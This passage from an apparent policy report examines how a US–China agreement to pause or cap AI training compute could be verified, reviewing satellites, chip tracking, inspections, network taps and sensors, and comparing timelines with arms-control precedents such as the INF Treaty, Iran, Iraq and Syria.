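Money can fix the shortage of boxes, but procedures and trust require the other government to take part, and the two governments have agreed on very little so far. They have not finished the groundwork even for a channel to report AI accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries can agree on. If he is right, inspection procedures are a long way off.

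Trust is also lacking. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, there is concern in China about tampering and backdoors in the chips that the United States licenses for sale there. An American monitoring device would raise even more suspicion, since its purpose is to watch.

The table compares what each tool would check under a pause that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and under a cap of 10²⁶. The limit for the pause comes from the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Three other proposals set their strict limits at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

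| Tool | What it checks under a pause | What it checks under a cap | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Whether there are undeclared data centres, though small ones can also break the rule | Whether there are undeclared data centres large enough to break the rule | In use |
| Chip sales records | Whether a country has declared all its chips | The same | In use, with gaps |
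| Human inspectors | Whether training has stopped | How much computation each run has used | Available if governments admit them |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether work declared as serving customers really is that | Whether each run was as small as its owner says | Pilots on single racks |
| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training at all | When a run starts and stops | Laboratory tests |
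| Tamper-resistant chips | Nothing to check, if the chips refuse to train | Nothing to check, if the chips stop at the limit | Research |

### What governments could use now

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. At about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, a data centre needs cooling towers or water chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a hotel. *How to Catch a GPU* describes an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.

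That protects the cap much better than the pause. A hidden site with 1,000 of the chips from the earlier examples would need more than six years to break the cap, but only 23 days to break the pause. The pause is therefore easier to check than the cap only at data centres that inspectors know about.

Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Anyone who gathered a tenth of those in one place could break the cap in about 23 days. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers sites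 with only 15% of the chips.

Governments could do better than private researchers because they can demand manufacturers' records. Scher and Thiergart (2024) report in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. They recommend tracking new chips from the factory onwards, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret buildings. The millions of chips already sold are harder to account for because nobody tracked them centrally.

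If a deal came soon, intelligence agencies would have to fill many of the gaps, as IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation) points out. But they are better at finding data centres than at monitoring what happens inside them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study of possible agreements by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that a state can learn the broad outline of a rival's computing without the rival's help, but can't count on knowing continuously and in detail what the rival computes.

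Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2026 *Summary* of their work repeats that this needs almost no new technology. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone, so it has a strong interest in showing that a halt is possible. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the options, also rates on-site inspection as usable now. It warns that inspections take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgment by Miles Brundage and others that the most demanding kind of audit, designed to detect active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspections could therefore begin now, but it is less clear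 that they could catch a state that had prepared for them.

A pause that also bans research into better training methods would need inspectors to watch people as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop, too few for satellites to find. A colleague might report the work, however, and governments have experience paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Reporting a secret state project to a rival power would be much riskier than reporting fraud, so the paper suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

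*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view. Based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, it describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale computing. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, national intelligence and staff interviews). These need relatively little preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three use security features in the chips, taps on the network or sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three of these until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems.

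### What engineers are testing

Recomputation is a way to check what an owner says its chips have been doing. A network tap on the data centre's cables copies the data going in and out and calculates a short digital fingerprint of it. Any change to the data would change the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint alone. Inspectors keep the fingerprints and the owner keeps the data.

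Later, the inspectors pick some of the declared work, and the owner sends the full data to a small computing centre that both sides trust. If the fingerprints match, the data is genuine. The trusted centre then repeats the work and compares the results.

Inspectors would have to repeat only a small share of the work. If a cheat disguises a forbidden run as 500 ordinary jobs and inspectors repeat a random 1% of all jobs, the chance that they miss all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

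They must also show that the declared work accounts for enough of the chips' time to leave too little for a violation. Over 30 days, the data centre with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors have to account for more than 99% of that capacity to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, but only about a quarter to rule out one of 10²⁶, although in the second case unexplained time from several months could add up to a breach. This kind of accounting therefore suits a cap better than a pause. Under a pause, it may be simpler to switch off chips not needed for permitted work and check that they stay off.

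Verification equipment exists in very small quantities. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would fingerprint all of a data centre's traffic, but offers only a schematic design. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects that use real hardware. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team of attackers can try to defeat them. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

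Lucid's arrangement provides more useful evidence, because developers are poor judges of whether a state could defeat their own tool. Both companies stand to gain if the field succeeds, and Amodo's account includes no test results and mentions no Chinese partner. The pilots may soon show whether the tools work, but Beijing's willingness to accept them would remain untested.

Sensors are at an earlier stage. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that one H200 chip drew during permitted work, then looked for later activity that didn't match. The method flagged almost all the hidden training, usually within seconds, including training he had disguised in several ways.

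The result is promising, but it comes from one chip running a small model, and the test did not include a cheat who adjusts the disguises to beat the detector. The check can also fail without warning if the operator corrupts the original recordings. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in about nine hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could reduce the number by combining readings from many chips, but somebody would have to show that this works.

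### What is still research

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose chips that would enforce an agreement themselves. This approach would need the fewest inspections. Leading chips already have some of the groundwork, a feature called "confidential computing" that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think this could allow verification to start fairly soon on some of the world's AI chips. But nobody has shown that it would withstand an attack by a state that has the chip in its own laboratory.

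How well a location check works depends on who is trying to evade it. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places. If it answers a server within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as highly effective against smuggling and says it can be introduced with existing technology. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself. Another machine could then answer in the chip's place from the approved location.

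The export paper suggests using export enforcement to test tools that a later AI agreement could adopt. That would help with engineering and numbers, but it might hurt trust, because China would first see these tools used to enforce American restrictions on its industry.

The chip itself is the hardest part to trust. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China could therefore not be sure that an Nvidia chip had no hidden functions, and the United States would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip. Devices separate from the chip are easier to trust because they can be simpler. The two countries could make them together in an older type of factory, or each could take random samples apart.

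Harack and colleagues also propose that the two sides build and guard a neutral data centre together, where both could run checks on secret data without either seeing it. Recomputation needs something similar. Even once the engineering is finished, negotiators would have to settle where to put the data centre, who guards it and what happens to it if one side leaves the agreement.

### How long the missing tools would take

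Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify detailed rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can spread training over many small sites. Their estimates for separate parts of a verification system differ somewhat from Scher and Thiergart's.

| Tool | Estimated time | Source |
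|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared data centres | Available at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Simple monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processor fitted to existing chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure location checks built into chips | At least two years | Scher and Thiergart |
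| New safeguards inside AI chips | Several years before enough chips have them | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic. It covers the design, manufacture and installation of a narrow device, but according to the same study, many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using network devices at scale. The secure processor takes longer because it needs an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering.

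All these figures are informal and assume that somebody is doing the work. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart put secure on-chip tools at least two years away. Two years later the tools are still not available, and according to MIRI's 2026 summary, current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key. This doesn't refute the estimate, because so few people have been working on the problem. IFP reports that the whole field has, "by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people". For the same reason, Harack and colleagues' five years should count from the start of a serious programme, not from their study's publication in 2025.

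Verification tools may also become less effective as training methods change, because inspectors have less to find when developers need less computing power or can spread it over many small sites.

IFP proposes a programme to begin the development work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would lead a consortium with industry to set goals, fund teams and build test facilities. Two federal research agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million and a suitable cluster for prototypes tens of millions. These sums are too high for most university laboratories but small for a government that wants the option of a treaty.

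The most useful proposal is a contest in which each team receives a small computing cluster and signs mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that another team cheated. This would test verification tools against opponents rewarded for defeating them, which is probably as close as a public competition can get to testing them against a hostile state. A pilot data centre would then show whether the tools work together at an acceptable cost.

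The plan is weaker on procedures and trust. It recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and having national AI institutes work together on the technology. But the consortium would be largely American, and the same report urges Congress to tighten the controls on chips and chip-making equipment that China resents. Beijing could therefore refuse to install the tools, even if five years of this work made them excellent.

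Joint research might avoid that outcome. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. It discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and considers verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also looks at how the two countries could do research that both would trust. Shih and colleagues say that the methods "vary in maturity" and that practical arrangements need more testing and contact with public authorities. Their cooperation shows that experts from both countries can discuss the subject in some detail, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

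### Whether an agreement needs new technology

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja think the two powers could manage without most of these devices. In AI Frontiers in August 2026, they proposed an alternative they call whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could enter data centres, question staff and read internal messages, code, experiment records and data on chip use. Companies already keep most of these records, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read them. The inspectors could use AI systems to search the records.

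Under a pause, inspectors would search the company's job records for any training run above the limit. Under a cap, they would add up the computation in each run. They could also check rules that have little to do with the size of a run, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research without supervision. Inspectors who read a project's messages and code could often tell whether a person or a machine came up with the research run on a chip, which they couldn't learn from a power meter.

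AI Frontiers describes, and then rejects, the opposing view that governments would refuse inspection unless it protected their secrets, and that the tools for protecting them can't yet withstand a state trying to defeat them. Some Chinese experts also hope for checks that reveal little. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues for tamper-evident records and says that cryptography can already prove facts to outsiders without exposing a model or its data. That is true of the mathematics, but engineers have not finished applying it to everything a large data centre does, against a state that wants to cheat.

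IFP takes a position between the two. It accepts that governments could reach a reliable agreement today if they relied on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. But it expects such measures to be blunt, and without better tools, "pacing" frontier AI "could become a euphemism for pausing". On this view, low-tech inspection is enough for a pause, and new tools matter because they would make narrower limits possible. Choussat and Khoja would disagree about the narrower limits. Both sides accept that inspectors with enough access could see a great deal, and they differ mainly on whether a government would accept having to disclose so much.

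History only partly supports Choussat and Khoja. They point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them, whereas an inspector who reads a laboratory's code may learn how to build its model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is closer to the daily presence that whole-lab inspection requires, but those inspectors work for the same country as the plant.

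Whole-lab inspection is the easiest option for rival governments to trust, because each would send its own people instead of relying on a device the other had built. It is less certain to work against a determined state, because inspectors would depend heavily on the inspected company's records and a government could move forbidden work to a site they never visited. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for such sites by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the declared chips, then checking satellite images and electricity use. Without much better records than the public ones, the million or so missing chips would leave room for a large secret project.

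The two countries also lack procedures to build on. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms, but current rules give independent outsiders no continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Dario Amodei has proposed such a role for outside evaluators in the United States, but no regulation requires it there either. Each government would have to give a rival's inspectors more access than its own law now gives independent experts. That could change quickly if both leaders wanted it, but someone would still have to write rules on which rooms inspectors may enter, which messages they may read and what they may take away.

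Choussat and Khoja expect inspectors to sustain an agreement for many years while engineers develop better tools. Gan's model suggests that there may be less time. In its main example, cooperation ends after about 19 months, but the secure processor for existing chips would take two to three years. Gan's dates depend on invented payoffs, and whole-lab inspection may be cheaper than the monitoring in the model. Even so, a government that planned to rely on inspectors at first would have good reason to start work on the devices before sending the inspectors.

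## How long past arms control agreements took to become verifiable

The wait between a political agreement and the first working inspection has ranged from 17 days, for Syria's chemical weapons in 2013, to almost four and a half years, for the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The need to train inspectors or build equipment explains only part of the difference, because some governments already had both and were waiting for a parliament to vote.

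### Four intervals and nine cases

The time an agreement takes to become verifiable has four parts:

1. Negotiation runs from the start of formal talks to signature.
2. Signature to entry into force is the time before the obligations bind anyone. Ratification, the formal approval that often needs a vote in parliament, usually happens here.
3. Entry into force to first inspection is the time before an inspector first checks something under the new terms.
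4. First inspection to full operation ends when the main checks in the original plan are all working.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. START I limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, and New START limited those of the United States and Russia. Iran reached an interim deal with six powers on its nuclear programme in 2013 and a final one in 2015. Under threat, Iraq accepted inspections in 1991 and Syria accepted them in 2013.

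For deals that nobody signed, the table gives the day on which governments settled the terms. The length of each interval is in brackets.

| Agreement | Negotiation | Signed or agreed | In force | First inspection | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | About 3 years | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 (20 months) | 1972 (about 2 years) | Varies by country |
| INF Treaty | 33 months | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 (6 months) | 1 July 1988 (1 month) | 21 March 1990 (21 months) |
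| START I | 9 years | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 (40 months) | March 1995 (3 months) | June 1995 (4 months) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 9 years | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 (51 months) | June 1997 (1 month) | No single date |
| New START | 11 months | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 (10 months) | April 2011 (2 months) | No separate phase |
| Iran, interim deal | 6 weeks | 24 November 2013 | 20 January 2014 (8 weeks) | Same day | Most checks by early February 2014 (under 3 weeks) |
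| Iran, final deal | 17 months | 14 July 2015 | 16 January 2016 (6 months) | Same day | Most checks at once |
| Iraq | None | 3 April 1991 | 6 April 1991 (3 days) | Mid-May 1991 (under 6 weeks) | October 1994 (41 months) |
| Syria | 3 days | 14 September 2013 | 27 September 2013 (13 days) | 1 October 2013 (4 days) | 7 November 2013, except one site (5 weeks) |

The negotiation figures are the least reliable because it is often unclear when talks began. The INF figure excludes the first round of talks, which collapsed in 1983, and the six-week figure for Iran's interim deal excludes secret American–Iranian meetings earlier in 2013. There was no negotiation with Iraq because the UN Security Council set the terms after the Gulf War.

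The nine cases also started from very different positions.

| Agreement | Already in place | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected individual nuclear plants | Rules for inspecting a whole country, and an agreement with each one |
| INF Treaty | Satellites and a little experience of inspecting military exercises | Inspection agencies, detailed procedures and an X-ray scanner |
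| START I | The INF inspectors, their agencies and a permanent post at a Soviet missile factory | Procedures for submarines, bombers and warhead counts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Trial inspections held during the talks | An international organisation with its own inspectors |
| New START | Inspectors and methods from START I | Revised procedures for counting warheads |
| Iran, interim deal | IAEA inspectors, cameras and seals at the main sites | More staff and equipment, and access to workshops |
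| Iran, final deal | The enlarged IAEA team from the interim deal | Further instruments and wider access |
| Iraq | IAEA inspectors who knew the declared nuclear sites | A UN commission for chemical and biological weapons and missiles |
| Syria | The inspectors, laboratories and rules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Transport, security and a joint mission with the UN |

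### The INF Treaty: an inspectorate built in six months

The INF Treaty is the closest of these cases to a US–China agreement on AI, because two rivals negotiated it and each sent its own inspectors to the other. The United States had proposed on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years but had hardly ever carried one out. *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, part of a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes one of the few precedents. From 1987, the Stockholm Document let teams of four officers observe large military exercises in Europe. Its 35 members made five such inspections that year, only one of them by the United States.

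A military task force began planning an American inspection agency a week before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty. According to the chronology published by FAS, Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) on 15 January 1988, and its first 40 staff arrived on 8 February. In March, its director led a delegation to Moscow to discuss how the inspections would work. From mid-April to 9 June, the agency rehearsed inspections at 31 American missile facilities in the United States and Europe.

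Meanwhile, the US Senate began debating the treaty on 16 May, after the two foreign ministers had settled the last disputes over implementation, and approved it on 27 May by 93 votes to 5. On 21 May, the two sides were still correcting the coordinates of missile sites and the dimensions of missiles in their declarations. The treaty entered into force on 1 June but did not allow inspections of the declared sites for another 30 days. The first American team flew to Moscow on the first permitted day. By then OSIA had trained 20 teams, according to FAS's *First American Inspections*.

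Ratification took up the six months between signature and entry into force, and the inspectors needed nearly all of that time to prepare. Their rehearsals ended eight days after the treaty took effect. If the Senate had voted in January, the United States would have had a treaty but nobody trained to verify it. Having inspectors ready at signature would have saved time only if the Senate had also moved faster.

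The inspectors could prepare this quickly partly because their work was simple. They had to count and measure missiles that the other side had already listed. An OSIA brochure pictures their equipment as scales, measuring tapes, a rod and a camera. By 29 August, the two sides had finished checking each other's declarations. Official figures for the American share of these checks differ. The chronology gives 133 inspections, while another page of the history on FAS gives 114, covering 129 sites.

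The Soviet factory at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. The SS-25 closely resembled the banned SS-20, and both left the factory inside closed containers. American inspectors at the gate needed a more advanced tool, an X-ray machine called CargoScan, to tell them apart. The treaty allowed them to use it only after the two sides had signed a memorandum on how it would work.

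Engineers put the machine's modules in place by November 1989. The two sides signed the memorandum in December, and engineers installed the X-ray source in January. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported "considerable delay" in building and testing the machine, and then a dispute over its use that led to what was probably the highest-level complaint under the treaty up to then. Technical changes met the Soviet objections, and CargoScan began operating on 21 March 1990, almost 21 months after the first inspection.

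Until then, the inspectors at Votkinsk used less precise tools. They had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured whether a railway car or truck was large enough to hold a banned missile, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Soviet inspectors at an American factory in Utah made the same measurement with a striped pole. Inspectors could use these tools to decide which vehicles to examine, but not to identify the missile inside.

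The rest of the treaty could proceed before CargoScan was ready, because inspectors needed no special equipment to see a missile destroyed. By the end of May 1989, ten months before the machine worked, American inspectors had watched the Soviet Union destroy 945 missiles, just over half of the eventual 1,846.

Verifying a pause on AI training would resemble verifying the destruction of missiles, at least at declared data centres where the owner can switch off the chips and inspectors can check that they stay off. A cap is more like the rule at Votkinsk, because it permits one activity and bans another that looks almost the same from outside. Two powers that wanted to start quickly could therefore begin with a pause and move to a cap once the more precise tools needed to verify it were ready. They would have to accept that those tools might arrive late, as CargoScan did, and that they would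 give up more under a pause than under a cap while they waited.

### Iran in 2013: inspectors already in the country

On 24 November 2013, Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed on a Joint Plan of Action. For six months, Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5%, dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to 20%, and halt further progress at its main nuclear sites. In return, it would get limited sanctions relief while the parties negotiated a final deal.

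The IAEA's safeguards agreement with Iran had been in force since May 1974, so the agency did not have to establish itself there. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014) lists 17 nuclear facilities that Iran had declared, along with nine hospital sites that held nuclear material. Seals and cameras already covered the centrifuges in the declared enrichment plants.

Even so, eight weeks passed before the deal took effect. The parties spent this time clarifying what each measure meant, and did not agree on a starting date until 12 January 2014. The next day they formally asked the IAEA to verify the deal. The IAEA's *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014), a 17 January report to the agency's governing board, credits these clarifications with allowing the agency to develop its detailed monitoring plan. The delay therefore came mostly from settling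 the terms rather than from a shortage of inspectors.

On 18 January, IAEA inspectors began checking the stock of nuclear material at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant. On 20 January, Iran stopped producing 20% uranium and disconnected the groups of centrifuges it had linked for that purpose. The same day, the IAEA added surveillance at Fordow and the Natanz enrichment plant to confirm that the centrifuges stayed disconnected. That afternoon, Tero Varjoranta, the agency's head of safeguards, told reporters that Iran had done what it promised (*Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, 2014). The IAEA's governing board endorsed the work on 24 January.

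The agency still had to expand its work, with more frequent visits, more equipment and more sample analysis, at an estimated extra cost of 6 million euros over six months. Varjoranta expected this to roughly double the inspection team. Between 3 and 7 February, inspectors entered workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, which the existing safeguards had not covered. The deadline for visiting another uranium mine and a processing plant was later, on 15 May.

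These inspectors could confirm what was happening at declared sites but could not rule out secret ones. In its February report, the IAEA said it could give no credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The agency was still seeking entry to part of the Parchin military site, where it suspected weapons research. It reported that work there since its first request had seriously damaged its ability to learn what had happened.

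The final deal, agreed in July 2015, reused the enlarged team. It took effect six months later, but inspectors worked in Iran throughout that time. Iran first had to complete a list of nuclear measures, and IAEA (2016) confirmed on 16 January 2016 that it had. The parties had agreed to this wait, since Iran would receive most of its sanctions relief only after the inspectors' report.

An AI cap could become verifiable this quickly only if inspectors were already visiting data centres for another reason. The modest deal that Daley analyses, in which each power declares its large training runs in advance, could provide that reason. If both sides let inspectors check the declarations, a later cap would mainly require more visits and wider access. The first deal would then be worth signing even if it set no limits. But both powers would have to admit inspectors before either had agreed to any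 limits, and that is a lot to ask of governments that have not yet settled how to report accidents.

### Iraq in 1991: quick to enter, slow to finish

Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq, which had just lost the Gulf War and was under heavy sanctions, accepted three days later. The first IAEA team arrived in mid-May. The UN set up a Special Commission for the other weapons, staffed it largely with experts lent by governments, and sent its first chemical weapons team in June.

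The IAEA had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years under the NPT without discovering the secret weapons programme. Its inspectors knew the country and some of the buildings, but they still had to learn to look for things that Iraq had not declared.

Getting access soon became the main obstacle. In late June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to approach trucks that were carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. In October the Security Council approved plans for long-term monitoring, which Iraq refused to accept until November 1993. The monitoring system was working by October 1994. Iraq's refusal took up more of those three and a half years than the technical work of installing cameras, tagging equipment and collecting declarations.

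Even then, the inspectors did not have a complete picture. Iraq admitted only in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. It had accepted the arrangement because it had little choice, and it cooperated as little as it could. A nuclear power that signed an AI agreement voluntarily might cooperate more, but if it didn't, the other side could not force inspections on it.

### Syria in 2013: an existing organisation in a crisis

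On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, after three days of talks in Geneva, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The convention would not formally bind it until 14 October, but Syria agreed to apply it provisionally so inspections could begin before then. The OPCW decision, included in Ban's *Letter dated 27 September 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), required inspections to begin by 1 October and cover every declared facility within 30 days. Syria had until 1 November to destroy its equipment for producing chemical weapons and filling munitions, and it had to let inspectors into any site in the country.

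A team of 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff reached Damascus on 1 October, four days after the decision (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, *OPCW-UN team arrives in Damascus and sets up operational base*, 2013). After ten days, inspectors had visited three sites, and by 22 October they had inspected 37 of the 41 declared facilities. The other four were too dangerous to visit because of Syria's civil war. By 7 November, inspectors had verified all but one of the 23 declared sites.

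In its first monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013), the OPCW judged that it had enough staff for its work in Syria in October and November, although it also brought back two former employees. It bought extra equipment, and governments lent it aircraft and armoured vehicles. Inspectors had already been at work for two weeks when the formal joint mission with the UN was established on 16 October. The OPCW had spent the previous 16 years inspecting chemical weapons in other countries, so it already had laboratories, training and rules, and developing them added no time to Syria's timetable.

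Threats and pressure from an ally also mattered. The United States threatened to bomb Syria if it refused, and Russia, Syria's strongest ally on the Security Council, told it to accept. US Secretary of State John Kerry called the Security Council resolution "precedent-setting", according to the Arms Control Association's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms*, but the OPCW's decision stated that it set no precedent.

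In October 2013, the inspectors found that the facilities they visited matched Syria's declaration. But the declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW had certified only what Syria had declared, as Al-Bab (2025) points out. The gaps became much clearer after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW suspected about 100 sites beyond the 26 that Syria had acknowledged.

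*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the Ghouta attack. According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, the new government added a production facility and two storage sites to the declaration in June and said more work was needed to establish the full extent of the programme. The first inspection took 17 days to arrange, but a reasonably accurate declaration has taken more than 12 years, a change of government and the new rulers' help.

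An AI agreement could have the same gap. Inspectors might reach every declared data centre within a month of the deal, and the leaders could truthfully announce that the declarations were correct. They would still know nothing about the million or so advanced chips that nobody has traced. A hidden data centre could be enough for a breakout, whereas Syria's hidden bombs, though dangerous, did not let it overtake a rival.

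### Which delays were technical

For the INF Treaty, START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, between 83% and 97% of the time from signature to first inspection came before entry into force. Governments also train inspectors and write procedures while they wait for ratification, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the delay was due to politics and how much to preparation. A better test is how long inspectors would still have needed to prepare if every government had ratified immediately.

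The INF Treaty took about six months to become verifiable, and START I probably took very little time. President George H. W. Bush gave OSIA the job of preparing for START inspections in June 1990, more than a year before the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union then broke up, leaving nuclear weapons in four countries. Trained inspectors waited years for the treaty to take effect, which happened only in December 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons.

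Inspections can also stop between treaties, even when both sides are ready to carry them out. START I expired on 5 December 2009, four months before the United States and Russia signed its successor, New START. Both countries had experienced inspectors and agreed on most of the methods, but neither had a legal right to inspect the other's bases. Inspections resumed in April 2011, after a gap of about 16 months. Inspectors for an AI agreement could lose access in the same way if one deal ended before the next began, which might happen under the five-year cap that Finke recommends.

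The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to classify because an entire organisation had to be created. Under its text, the convention could not enter into force until two years after it opened for signature, however quickly states ratified it. That gave a preparatory commission time to write procedures and recruit inspectors. Two years is therefore a rough upper estimate of the technical delay that the negotiators expected. The convention also needed 65 ratifications, the last of which came in October 1996, and waiting for them added 27 months to the two-year minimum.

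The NPT entered into force in March 1970, before the details of inspection were settled. It left those to separate agreements between the IAEA and each country. A committee wrote a model for these agreements between June 1970 and March 1971, and the agency published it in 1972. The first agreement to enter into force was Finland's, in February 1972, so no inspection under the new system could have happened earlier. The treaty gave its original members about two years to bring their agreements into force, and Iran missed that deadline by more than two years.

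The IAEA had existed since 1957 and already employed inspectors, so the delay in verifying the NPT was over procedures. Finished hardware does least to prevent this kind of delay, because even a perfected network tap would need agreed rules for its use. The NPT committee took nine months to write its model safeguards agreement, and it was writing for many countries that had already promised not to build nuclear weapons.

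CargoScan had all three kinds of delay. Engineers took longer than planned to build it, diplomats had to agree on a memorandum before anyone could use it, and the two sides then argued over how it worked in practice. An AI monitoring device would probably face the same delays. Building and testing it before talks would remove only the first, unless engineers from both countries tested it and wrote the operating rules together.

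### How far the record can be trusted

Nine cases are too few for a reliable average, and they are not independent. START I reused the inspectors of the INF Treaty, and New START reused those of START I. Four of the nine cases involve the IAEA. If the IAEA or OSIA had been badly run, several of the agreements would have taken longer to become verifiable.

Two of the three shortest waits for a first inspection were in Iraq and Syria, which both accepted inspections under coercion. Neither could demand the right to inspect the countries threatening it, so the arrangements left out most of what rivals bargain over. Iran was also under severe sanctions, but it negotiated its terms. The United States and China could not impose inspections on each other in this way, so their timetable would depend on what each was willing to accept, as the INF Treaty's did.

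The agreements that governments sign are also likely to be the easiest to verify. Suppose governments consider ten agreements, five that would take six months to make verifiable and five that would take five years. If they sign all the easy ones and only one of the hard ones, the signed agreements take 15 months on average, compared with 33 months for all ten. The historical record of signed agreements leaves out the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, for example. It also leaves out most of the time that scientists spent on detecting nuclear tests, because they did that work before there was an agreement to count from.

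AI may be one of the harder cases. The INF inspectors mainly measured large metal objects, and even CargoScan used X-rays, a technology already decades old. Inspectors checking a cap on AI training would have to judge what computers were doing, partly with devices that exist only as prototypes.

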